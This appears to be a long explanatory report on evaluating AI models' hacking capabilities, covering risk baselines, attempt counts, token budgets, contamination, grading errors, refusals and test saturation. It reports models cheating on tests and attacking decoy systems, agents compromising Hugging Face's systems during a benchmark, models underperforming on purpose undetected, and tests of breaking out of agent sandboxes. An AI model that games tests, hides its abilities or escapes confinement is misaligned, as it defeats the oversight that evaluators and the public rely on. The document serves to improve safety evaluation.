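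The team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each stage of each type, they considered how much time, effort and knowledge attackers need and how easily attackers can repeat the stage at scale. They then chose tests for the stages where AI could remove a bottleneck.

How much a model lowers the cost of an attack depends on which stage it helps with. For example, a hypothetical attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is spent on finding a vulnerability and $20,000 on everything else. A model that makes finding the vulnerability 90% cheaper cuts the total to $28,000, while one that makes everything else 90% cheaper cuts it only to $82,000, even if the second model passes more tests.

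Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 12: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (A later passage of the paper gives 11, including one hard challenge, possibly because the team ran the model with two sets of software.) The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that it could make attackers faster but could not give them breakthrough abilities.

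That result is now only of historical interest, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges eight months later. But Google allowed Gemini 3 Pro up to 200 attempts per challenge, compared with an average of about 25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the extra attempts may explain part of the increase.

The framework is a good guide to which tests to run, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would save by using a model that solves, say, four medium challenges. To estimate that, Google would need to measure how long people take to complete the same stage of an attack with and without the model. The paper's chart of possible cost reductions is based on the challenge results instead.

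### One score against three baselines

The invented developer's new model scored 65% on its hacking test. Suppose the developer also recorded what each attempt cost, and paid professionals to do the same tasks at $60 an hour for four hours each.

| | Previous model | New model | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| Cost per attempt | $80 | $6.50 | $240 |
| Cost per solved task | $200 | $10 | $253 |

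The new model's score is alarming compared with the previous model's, which was 25 points lower, but looks modest compared with the professionals', since the new model fails seven times as often as they do. The cost comparison is also alarming, because an attacker with $10,000 could pay professionals to complete about 40 tasks or use the model to complete 1,000. The previous model cost nearly as much per solved task as the professionals did, so attackers had little reason to switch to it.

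The right comparison depends on the threshold. If the developer is worried about criminals attacking thousands of ordinary companies, cost matters most, because a criminal whose attack fails can move on to the next company. The comparison with professionals is more informative for a threshold about breaking into one hardened target. The model may be unable to solve the hardest 35% of tasks at any price, and an attack that depends on one of them would then fail.

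The free model that solves 63% of the tasks could change the verdict again. If criminals can run it for $7 per attempt, or $11 per solved task, the new model gives them almost no cost advantage either. The dispute over marginal risk is about whether this should reassure anyone.

### Whether rival models belong in the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used.

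There is a reasonable case for including rival models, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another protects hardly anyone and denies it to defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with published weights, and describes the added risk as minimal if a model merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also says that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, and that developers should test again after any material change to the model or its tools.

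*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

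Meta goes further and says a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this could leave two equally dangerous models both below the threshold, because either one could enable the scenario without the other.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know enough about a rival's model to use such a clause safely. The company would have to establish what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies already find it hard to assess their own models. Even if the two models are equally capable, criminals may not know about the rival's model, may find it harder to use, or may get more from using both together.

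Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. This works because regulators already consider the existing systems acceptably safe. Nobody has established that the most capable AI models are acceptably safe, so a company that copies the least careful developer may repeat that developer's mistake.

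The post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea of marginal risk, calling it an excuse for building dangerous systems. An example in the discussion beneath it has three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Any two of them make a disaster 96% likely, and the third raises that to 99.2%, an increase of only about three percentage points. All three could therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk. The example is extreme, but it shows that a developer's marginal risk can be low because the other developers are so dangerous.

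A rising baseline can also keep models from crossing a threshold. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI, and the threshold is an uplift of 10 percentage points. Four companies in turn release models that raise the success rate to 13%, 21%, 29% and 37%. Each model raises the previous success rate by only eight points, so none reaches the threshold. Compared with having no AI, the second model crosses it with an uplift of 16 points, and the fourth reaches 32.

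A fixed baseline prevents this, but once the second model has crossed the threshold, every later model of similar ability crosses it too, even if it is weaker than the models criminals already use. The best solution is to report both comparisons and use them for different decisions. The fixed baseline should determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The comparison with rivals can then help decide which safeguards are still worthwhile, under conditions at least as strict as OpenAI's.

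Developers will find a fixed baseline harder to measure as fewer people work without AI. They can partly solve this by keeping the results of earlier control groups, such as the participants without AI in RAND's trial, and giving later models the same challenges. This works only while the challenges stay out of training data and still resemble the systems attackers face.

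## Running the tests so that a low score can be trusted

All of these comparisons assume that the score shows what the model can do, but a low score may only reflect how the developer ran the test. Failing a hacking challenge shows only that this version of the model did not succeed with the tools, computing power and number of attempts the developer allowed. An attacker may have better tools and keep trying for longer.

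Before a developer treats a failure as reassuring, it has to work hard at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance in the test. It also has to check where the model failed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

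### How many attempts to count

Developers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task with a success chance of p per attempt, and attempts that are independent of each other, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The part after the minus sign is the chance that every attempt fails. A model with a 10% chance per attempt fails 12 times in a row 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so its pass@12 is 72%.

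| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 30% | 83% | 99% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Pass@12 is nearly the same for a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts as for one that succeeds on 90%, so it is a poor measure of consistency. It is much better at revealing abilities that a model shows only occasionally.

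The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a test on any one attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 10%, but its pass@12 is only 47%, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it can't do.

OpenAI used pass@12 for its professional CTF challenges because it wanted to measure the model's peak performance. Someone who finds an advanced exploit can use it repeatedly, so one success may be enough. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI used pass@1, the success rate on single attempts, because that test is meant to measure consistency.

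The CTF score also depends on how solved challenges are counted. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times. If it had picked 12 of those runs at random, a challenge that the model solved only once would have had a 75% chance of counting as solved. The company writes that it used "the best set of rollouts", which may mean that a single success always counted. Anyone who sets a trigger score based on pass@12 needs to specify which method applies.

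The right measure depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker:

- Someone who searches for a zero-day in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail in private. Pass@k suits this attacker, but 12 attempts may be far too few. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 95% over 300 attempts.
- A criminal who tries each of 1,000 companies once needs pass@1. With a 10% chance per attempt, about 100 of the attacks succeed.
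- An intruder in a single monitored network can try again only until someone notices. If each failure carries a 20% chance of being shut out, a 10% chance per attempt becomes 35% over 12 attempts instead of 72%.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, to test whole attacks, in this case one with 32 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes about 20 machines across four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to explore, steal login details, move from machine to machine, work out how unfamiliar software works and copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

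McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so testers can see how far a model got even if it did not finish. The model uses a simple program that lets it reason, run a command and read the result before deciding what to do next. It also has Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

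AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models kept completing more steps as the budget rose from 10 million to that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with less than 30 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. With 100 million, the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and sometimes completed all of them.

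The average number of steps is a slightly rough guide to the effect of the budget. For three of the models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs beyond that, so the change in sample may have affected those models' averages.

Running more attempts cannot make up for giving each attempt too few tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as much computing as one attempt of 100 million, but on the evidence so far all ten would fail to finish the range.

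On shorter tasks, splitting the token budget into several runs can help. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With a total of 10 million tokens, a single long run solved 66% of the tasks on average, while ten short runs solved 72% at least once. Splitting did not help when the total was below about 5 million tokens. On a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs even at the largest budget. The researchers did not make this comparison on hacking tasks.

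### When the score is still rising

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer can check whether it is still rising by comparing the scores at half the budget and at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the final doubling adds less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's 71 CTF challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

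On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a later version of Mythos Preview at a high one. But levelling off doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because better software might let it benefit from more tokens.

A small token budget is most misleading for long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a real attack.

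AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on their own private challenges. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer with a trigger score of 20% would clear this model after the smaller test but add safeguards after the larger one. The success rate rises by about 5 points each time the token budget doubles, so at that rate 100 million tokens would raise it to around 35%.

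Large token budgets are not very expensive for a developer. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. But costs rise quickly on harder tasks, because each further gain of a few points requires doubling the number of tokens.

Irregular suggests looking at how the cost per success changes with the budget. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI recommends using the budget with the lowest cost per success as a guide to how much to spend. That suits a threshold about cheap, large-scale crime, but a government that wants to break into one particular network may be willing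 to pay far more per success. A developer worried about that kind of attacker has to keep raising the budget until the score levels off.

METR (2026) draws a similar distinction. A developer can simply report the score if extra spending barely changes it, but if extra spending still brings large gains, the measure of ability has to take the spending into account.

### Why testers still use a cap

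AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that using the same limit makes new models comparable with old ones, and that without the limit the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do. It estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

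The capped score is therefore useful for comparing models but is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer should run the tests at both the old limit and a much larger budget, and use the larger-budget results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

### Agent software and tools

A language model only produces text. Agent software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of what has happened. The choice of software can greatly affect the score. In Lin and colleagues' test on a university network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. That was a single network, and the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

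AISI says that it and Irregular could not precisely separate the software's contribution from the model's. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple program for all their models in the main experiment. They did not measure how much a better program would raise scores, but they warn that software designed for a particular test can shift scores substantially.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run eventually reaches that limit. Compaction lets the run continue by replacing its earlier part with a summary that the model writes. Without something like this, a budget of 50 million tokens may be largely wasted.

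Testers also need a plan for models that stop early. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. OpenAI reports that Irregular then resumed the run. Recording a failure at that point would have measured the model's persistence more than its hacking ability, and a real attacker would have told it to continue.

Further training is harder to allow for. Someone with a copy of the weights could train the model on hacking tasks, and a developer that tests only its finished product won't measure how well the model can hack after that training. If the developer can't train a specialised version for the test, it should at least widen its safety margin.

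### What the testers tell the model

A hint can turn a failure into a success. In OpenAI's Binary Exploitation scenario, earlier models succeeded only after the testers supplied memory addresses. This showed that the models were missing just one piece, which a skilled attacker might have supplied, but not that they could carry out the whole attack alone. A developer learns most by testing without hints first, then adding them one at a time and reporting the results separately.

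OpenAI withheld source code from the models it tested on CVE-Bench. This is realistic for a company's private software, but CVE-Bench uses free and open-source applications, and an attacker who recognises one can download its code. The models might have scored higher with the code.

CVE-Bench also has an easier setting, in which the tester gives the model a description of the vulnerability. OpenAI did not use this setting, but it would better test whether criminals could use the model to exploit N-days, because criminals can read the published descriptions too.

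Feedback during the test can also affect the score. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the testers told the model whether it had completed the task. This seems fair for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. On other subjects, the effect of such feedback ranged from large to negligible. The researchers couldn't measure its effect on hacking because they had no hacking runs without it.

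### The version of the model and its safeguards

Developers often test a model before they have finished training it. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex was "near-final" when Irregular tested it. Testing early gives the testers more time, but the released model may be better than the one they tested.

AISI got higher scores from a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI reports that the newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Chance could explain some of the improvement, and AISI did not report what had changed in the model. Still, the newer version's results would have disproved any claim that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

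A developer should therefore repeat its most important tests on the version it plans to release. If there isn't time, it should treat the earlier score as a lower bound, as it would a score from a small token budget.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do without them, so the main test should use a version with its filters off and as little refusal training as possible. Otherwise a refusal may look like a lack of skill. Tests with the safeguards on are useful for measuring how much protection they provide.

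### Targets that don't fight back

Most of the choices so far can make a model look weaker than it is, but an undefended target can make it look stronger. In The Last Ones, nobody watches for intruders, there is no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. So the model can try noisy methods that might get an attacker thrown out of a real network within minutes.

The model also starts inside the network. Anterola and colleagues point out that this fixed starting point makes results comparable but leaves out a step that a real attacker has to complete. If a model could get into a company's network 20% of the time and finish the attack from there 60% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 12% of the time.

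These simplifications make a low score more convincing but a high score harder to interpret. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI's range includes some defences. In EDR Evasion, a model that sets off too many alarms is temporarily locked out. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and defenders who respond in real time. A developer could run the same attack with and without these defences to see how much of the score depends on their absence.

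### What to publish before the run

Developers often leave out test conditions that readers need. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results in software, mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget and 56% omitted the number of independent attempts per task.

For a hacking test that may decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, the developer should fix and publish at least these conditions before it starts:

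- **Model:** the exact version, how it differs from the one planned for release, and which safeguards are on.
- **Software:** the agent program and its version, the hacking tools, whether the model can search the web, and how the program handles long runs.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, time, commands and money for each attempt, with a rule for raising them if the score has not levelled off.
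- **Attempts:** how many the model gets at each task, and whether the score counts one success or the average.
- **Information:** the instructions, hints, source code and feedback that the model receives.
- **Target:** its defences, the access the model starts with, and what happens when it sets off an alarm.
- **Human help:** when testers may restart a run, repair a tool or answer a question.

If publishing a detail would help attackers or spoil the test, the developer can give it to an outside evaluator in advance instead. If the developer has to change a condition after the run starts, it should report results under both the old and new conditions.

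## Checking that the score measures hacking skill

A developer can set every test condition in advance, publish them all and still get a score that doesn't measure hacking skill. The model may have remembered a solution from its training data or found a shortcut, which usually raises the score. It may have refused to attempt the task, which lowers the score. The program that marks the answers may also make mistakes, which can raise or lower it. You can detect few of these faults from the score alone, so someone has to read a sample of the records of what the model did, including failed runs.

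### Solutions the model may remember

Hacking tests built from real software are especially prone to contamination, because security researchers publish the flaws they find and often explain how to exploit them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to write an exploit. It can earn credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running a program of the attacker's choice ("code execution").

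Because a model might have read about these flaws, Lee and Brumley's grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses fails. In their main experiment, 429 submissions contained such addresses and none earned credit. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, and they saw models recall general techniques, much as a human expert would.

In May 2026 the best model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result.

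A perfect score at minimal effort suggests that a model may be recalling answers, which takes less work than finding them, although a very capable model would also need little effort. OpenAI found stronger evidence of recall in the record of one run. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to achieve code execution. Changing the memory layout does not prevent this, because the model wrote a working exploit from a remembered idea. The check for code execution also confirms only that an exploit works, not that it uses the intended flaw.

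The usual correction is to test the model on flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI built a replacement for ExploitBench from such flaws. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on both tests for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

| | ExploitBench | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41, disclosed by May 2026 | 20, disclosed June–August 2026 |
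| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases |
| Credit | Partial credit for intermediate steps | Code execution only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

The two tests differ in other ways, so the 61-point drop can't be read as the effect of contamination. The replacement gives no credit for partial progress, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws it includes may be impossible to exploit under the test conditions. The two tests probably also count attempts differently. ExploitBench combines the best results of five attempts, but the new score looks like an average over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number.

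Sol's score fell by about as much as Astra's, which also suggests that the new test is harder. Astra's lead over Sol was 21.5 points on the old test and at least 27.5 on the new one. If Astra had led mainly because it remembered more, its lead should have shrunk. Astra therefore seems to be the better hacker, but we can't tell from these figures how much contamination added to its 100% on the old test.

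To measure that, a developer would have to score both sets of flaws in the same way and check that they are equally difficult. The developer could check difficulty by testing an older model whose training ended before either set became public. Suppose the older model scores 30% on both sets, while the new model scores 90% on the old flaws and 60% on the recent ones. Memory would be the most likely explanation for most of the new model's 30-point difference.

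How much contamination matters depends on the threshold. A model that remembers how to exploit an N-day is useful to criminals, but memory doesn't help it with a flaw that nobody has discovered. Astra found and exploited two zero-days during the replacement test, which is better evidence that it can find and exploit new flaws than any score on old ones.

### Answers that the grader marks wrongly

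In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find vulnerabilities in large JavaScript engines and prove each one with an input that triggers it. To confirm that the input triggers the intended flaw and not some other bug, the grader runs it on three versions of the program: the vulnerable version, one with that flaw repaired, and the latest version. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) presents this method as a way to recover valid answers that simpler graders discard.

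OpenAI used the public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol and later found that the grader couldn't reliably trace a bug to the right source files. Its mistakes limited how high a model could score, which OpenAI calls an "error ceiling". If a grader rejects 15% of correct answers, a perfect model scores only 85%, so no model will reach a trigger score of 90%.

A developer should suspect an error ceiling if several strong models level off at about the same score and fail the same tasks. It can confirm this by having experts mark a sample of the answers that the grader rejected, along with some that it accepted. To repair its grading, OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of each run and checks whether the submitted input stops working once the intended source files are fixed. The company also reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

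OpenAI reports scores of 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for Sol but doesn't say how much the new grader changed either one. Google's score of 88.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon is comparable only if Google used the same grader and the same tasks. OpenAI ran the May 2026 version of the benchmark, which had 183 vulnerabilities. The benchmark has since grown to 344 and now includes the Linux kernel.

AI graders need checking too. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to decide whether a successful exploit relied on the intended flaw. The researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two exploits, which used unrelated flaws. For most models, the researchers used both judges and asked people to settle disagreements.

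However, the Claude judge alone graded Mythos Preview's exploits. It had wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that the experts rejected, or about 7%. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes it credited to Mythos Preview would be mistakes, too few to move the model out of first place.

Lee and Brumley use fixed checks that give the same result every time, rather than AI judges. They credit a step only if the exploit works in all three rounds, deliberately undercounting unreliable exploits. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but an attacker who can try again may settle for an exploit that works one time in three.

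### Shortcuts and cheating

A shortcut is a way to get credit without doing the intended task. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a model captures a hidden flag if it gains unauthorised control of the target. A run counts as a success only if a judge also finds that the model used the flaw it was given. The table shows how much difference this second check makes.

| Model | Flags captured, of 898 | Intended exploits | Share that used the intended flaw |
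|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 (25%) | 157 (17%) | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 (23%) | 120 (13%) | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 (7%) | 54 (6%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 (4%) | 15 (2%) | 42% |

If the trigger score were 20%, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both reach it when all flags are counted, but neither would when only intended exploits are counted. Counting only intended exploits is better for comparing models on the same flaws. But many of the other flags came from models that noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and in rarer cases a model decided that the given flaw was a dead end and searched for a new one. These runs may be the most alarming in the test for a threshold about discovering vulnerabilities, so a developer should report both numbers.

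Other shortcuts, such as downloading a finished exploit, involve no relevant skill. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run. OpenAI says these limits reduce cheating and make it harder for a model to break out of the test environment. It had reason to worry about breakouts, because its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running ExploitGym. With these limits in place, Astra produced the intended exploit in 42.4% of cases and Sol in 30.3%. Real attackers have internet access, so an offline score may understate what they could achieve with the model.

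A developer can also test directly for a tendency to cheat. OpenAI added decoy systems to ExploitGym's hardest tasks, which a model could attack instead of solving the problem. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. (The launch announcement two days later gave 48% for Sol.) Astra's result makes it less likely that its score depends on such attacks, although it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

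METR had more trouble measuring Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives three results for the time horizon, which depend on how METR counts the runs in which it caught the model cheating. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

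| Runs with cheating count as | What this assumes | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | The model couldn't have done the task honestly | 11.3 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | The remaining tasks are representative | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | The model could have done the task honestly | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

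Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the runs in which the model cheated would remove data from some of METR's most informative tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR already has few long tasks, with only five of its 228 meant to take 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range are unstable even when a model doesn't cheat.

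How the developer counts cheating can also decide whether a model reaches a trigger set as a simple percentage. Suppose the invented developer's test has 100 tasks, and the model solves 65 properly, cheats on 10 and fails 25. Its score is 65% if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 72% if the developer discards the 10 tasks, and 75% if cheating counts as success. If the trigger is 70%, the model stays below it only under METR's rule.

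The developer should choose a rule before the test and publish the scores under both extremes. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the trigger, the developer needs to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex on the Cyber Range.

### Tasks the model refuses

The usual signs that refusals have lowered a score are many refusals in the records and a new model scoring below a weaker predecessor. OpenAI saw such a drop in score on a biology test, where 30% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers.

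When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals and these incomplete answers as successes. It states this rule in its biology assessments. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, the rule raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, which put it above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%.

The adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts every refused question as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out. On OpenAI's test, that method would give about 86% (38 correct answers out of 44), which is also above the threshold. But it assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the rest, and a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

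Counting refusals as successes works only if there are few of them. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under programmes that switch off the companies' filters for approved researchers. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks, and counting those as successes would raise its score from 6% to 10%. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of runs before the model used any tools. Counting those runs as successes would give GPT-5.5 a score of at least 88%, compared with 13% without the filters.

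If refusals are common, the developer should test a "helpful-only" version, which it has trained not to refuse. OpenAI uses such versions for its most demanding biology tests. But the extra training can also change the model's abilities. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is a good rule for hacking tests too.

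Giving up early is a separate problem that can look similar. Claude Opus 4.7 produced only 7 intended exploits in ExploitGym, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. In the recorded runs, it often stopped after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. The remedy is to tell the model to continue, not to count these runs as successes, since it may have been wrong about the flaw.

### Underperformance on purpose

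Developers report that some recent models can recognise a test and, if told to, can underperform without monitors reliably noticing.

The possibility that a model hides its ability weakens any verdict based on low scores. It barely affects verdicts based on high scores, since a model can't fake a working exploit on a properly graded test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would fail the test 10% of the time because of poor elicitation, and a model without it would always fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 9%. If there is also a 20% chance that a capable model would hide its ability, such a model would fail 28% of the time, and the chance that a model that failed has the ability rises to 22%.

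Running more attempts doesn't rule out hidden ability, because a model that hides its ability may do so on every attempt. A developer that wants to conclude from low scores that a model is below the threshold therefore needs other evidence, such as results from a version trained further on hacking tasks, or consistently weak results on related tasks where the model has no reason to hold back.

### When a test is saturated

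A test can become saturated well below 100% if some of its tasks can't be solved. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task in ExploitGym, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Scores that no longer rise with stronger models, more attempts or larger budgets are a better sign of saturation than a high score. An expert then has to check whether the remaining tasks can be solved and whether the grader is marking them correctly.

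OpenAI's hacking tests for Astra differ greatly in how much higher a better model could score. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and Sandbox Bench tests whether it can break through the kind of software used to confine AI agents.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
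| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench replacement | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Hacking tests can quickly become too easy for AI models, even when the tasks are new. Results on ExploitBench rose from 18 flaws fully exploited to a perfect score in less than four months. SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's reports and uses privately written programs to prevent contamination, but Astra solved 99.2% of its tasks within four attempts.

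A saturated test can still be useful for other purposes. Two months after Astra's perfect score, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) used ExploitBench to study whether agents get further when the software makes them continue after they would have stopped.

By September, seven months after the first model passed all of OpenAI's tests for High, the company had retired two of them, its CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. Retiring a test at that point means outsiders can't see how far later models exceed the threshold, and the record of progress ends when it matters most. The developer also loses a tested way to check smaller and cheaper models, which may reach the same level a year later.

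OpenAI handled two retired biology tests better. It reported Astra's and Sol's scores one last time and explained what was wrong with each test. In one, a variable name in the test environment revealed that each question had a single right answer, and some early versions of the model had detected this. OpenAI also published an indicative threshold for every current biology test, but none for the new hacking tests.

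A developer can keep the old and new tests comparable by running both on the same models. Suppose the invented developer's last three models scored 40%, 65% and 90% on the old test, and 5%, 20% and 45% on its replacement. The old trigger of 70% is a fifth of the way from 65% to 90%, so the equivalent trigger on the new test is a fifth of the way from 20% to 45%, or 25%. If contamination had inflated the third model's old score, the true equivalent would be higher, so a 25% trigger would err on the side of caution.

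Converting scores between the two tests requires several models that score well away from both ends of each scale. The published results for ExploitBench and its replacement have only two models in common, and one of them scored 100% on ExploitBench. Any stronger model would also score 100% there, so we can't use Astra's result to tell which ExploitBench score is equivalent to 39% on the replacement. Weaker models might all score close to zero on the replacement, because it gives no credit for partial progress.

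Partial credit would make the comparison easier. In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, neither GPT-5.5 nor the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved code execution on any of the 41 flaws. But GPT-5.5 built some of the necessary components for 13 of them, and Haiku built none. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this difference. If a developer scores the replacement test in the same way and introduces it while its best model is still around the middle of the old scale, it will have several overlapping results by the time it needs to retire the old test.

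## Working out how much of a result could be chance

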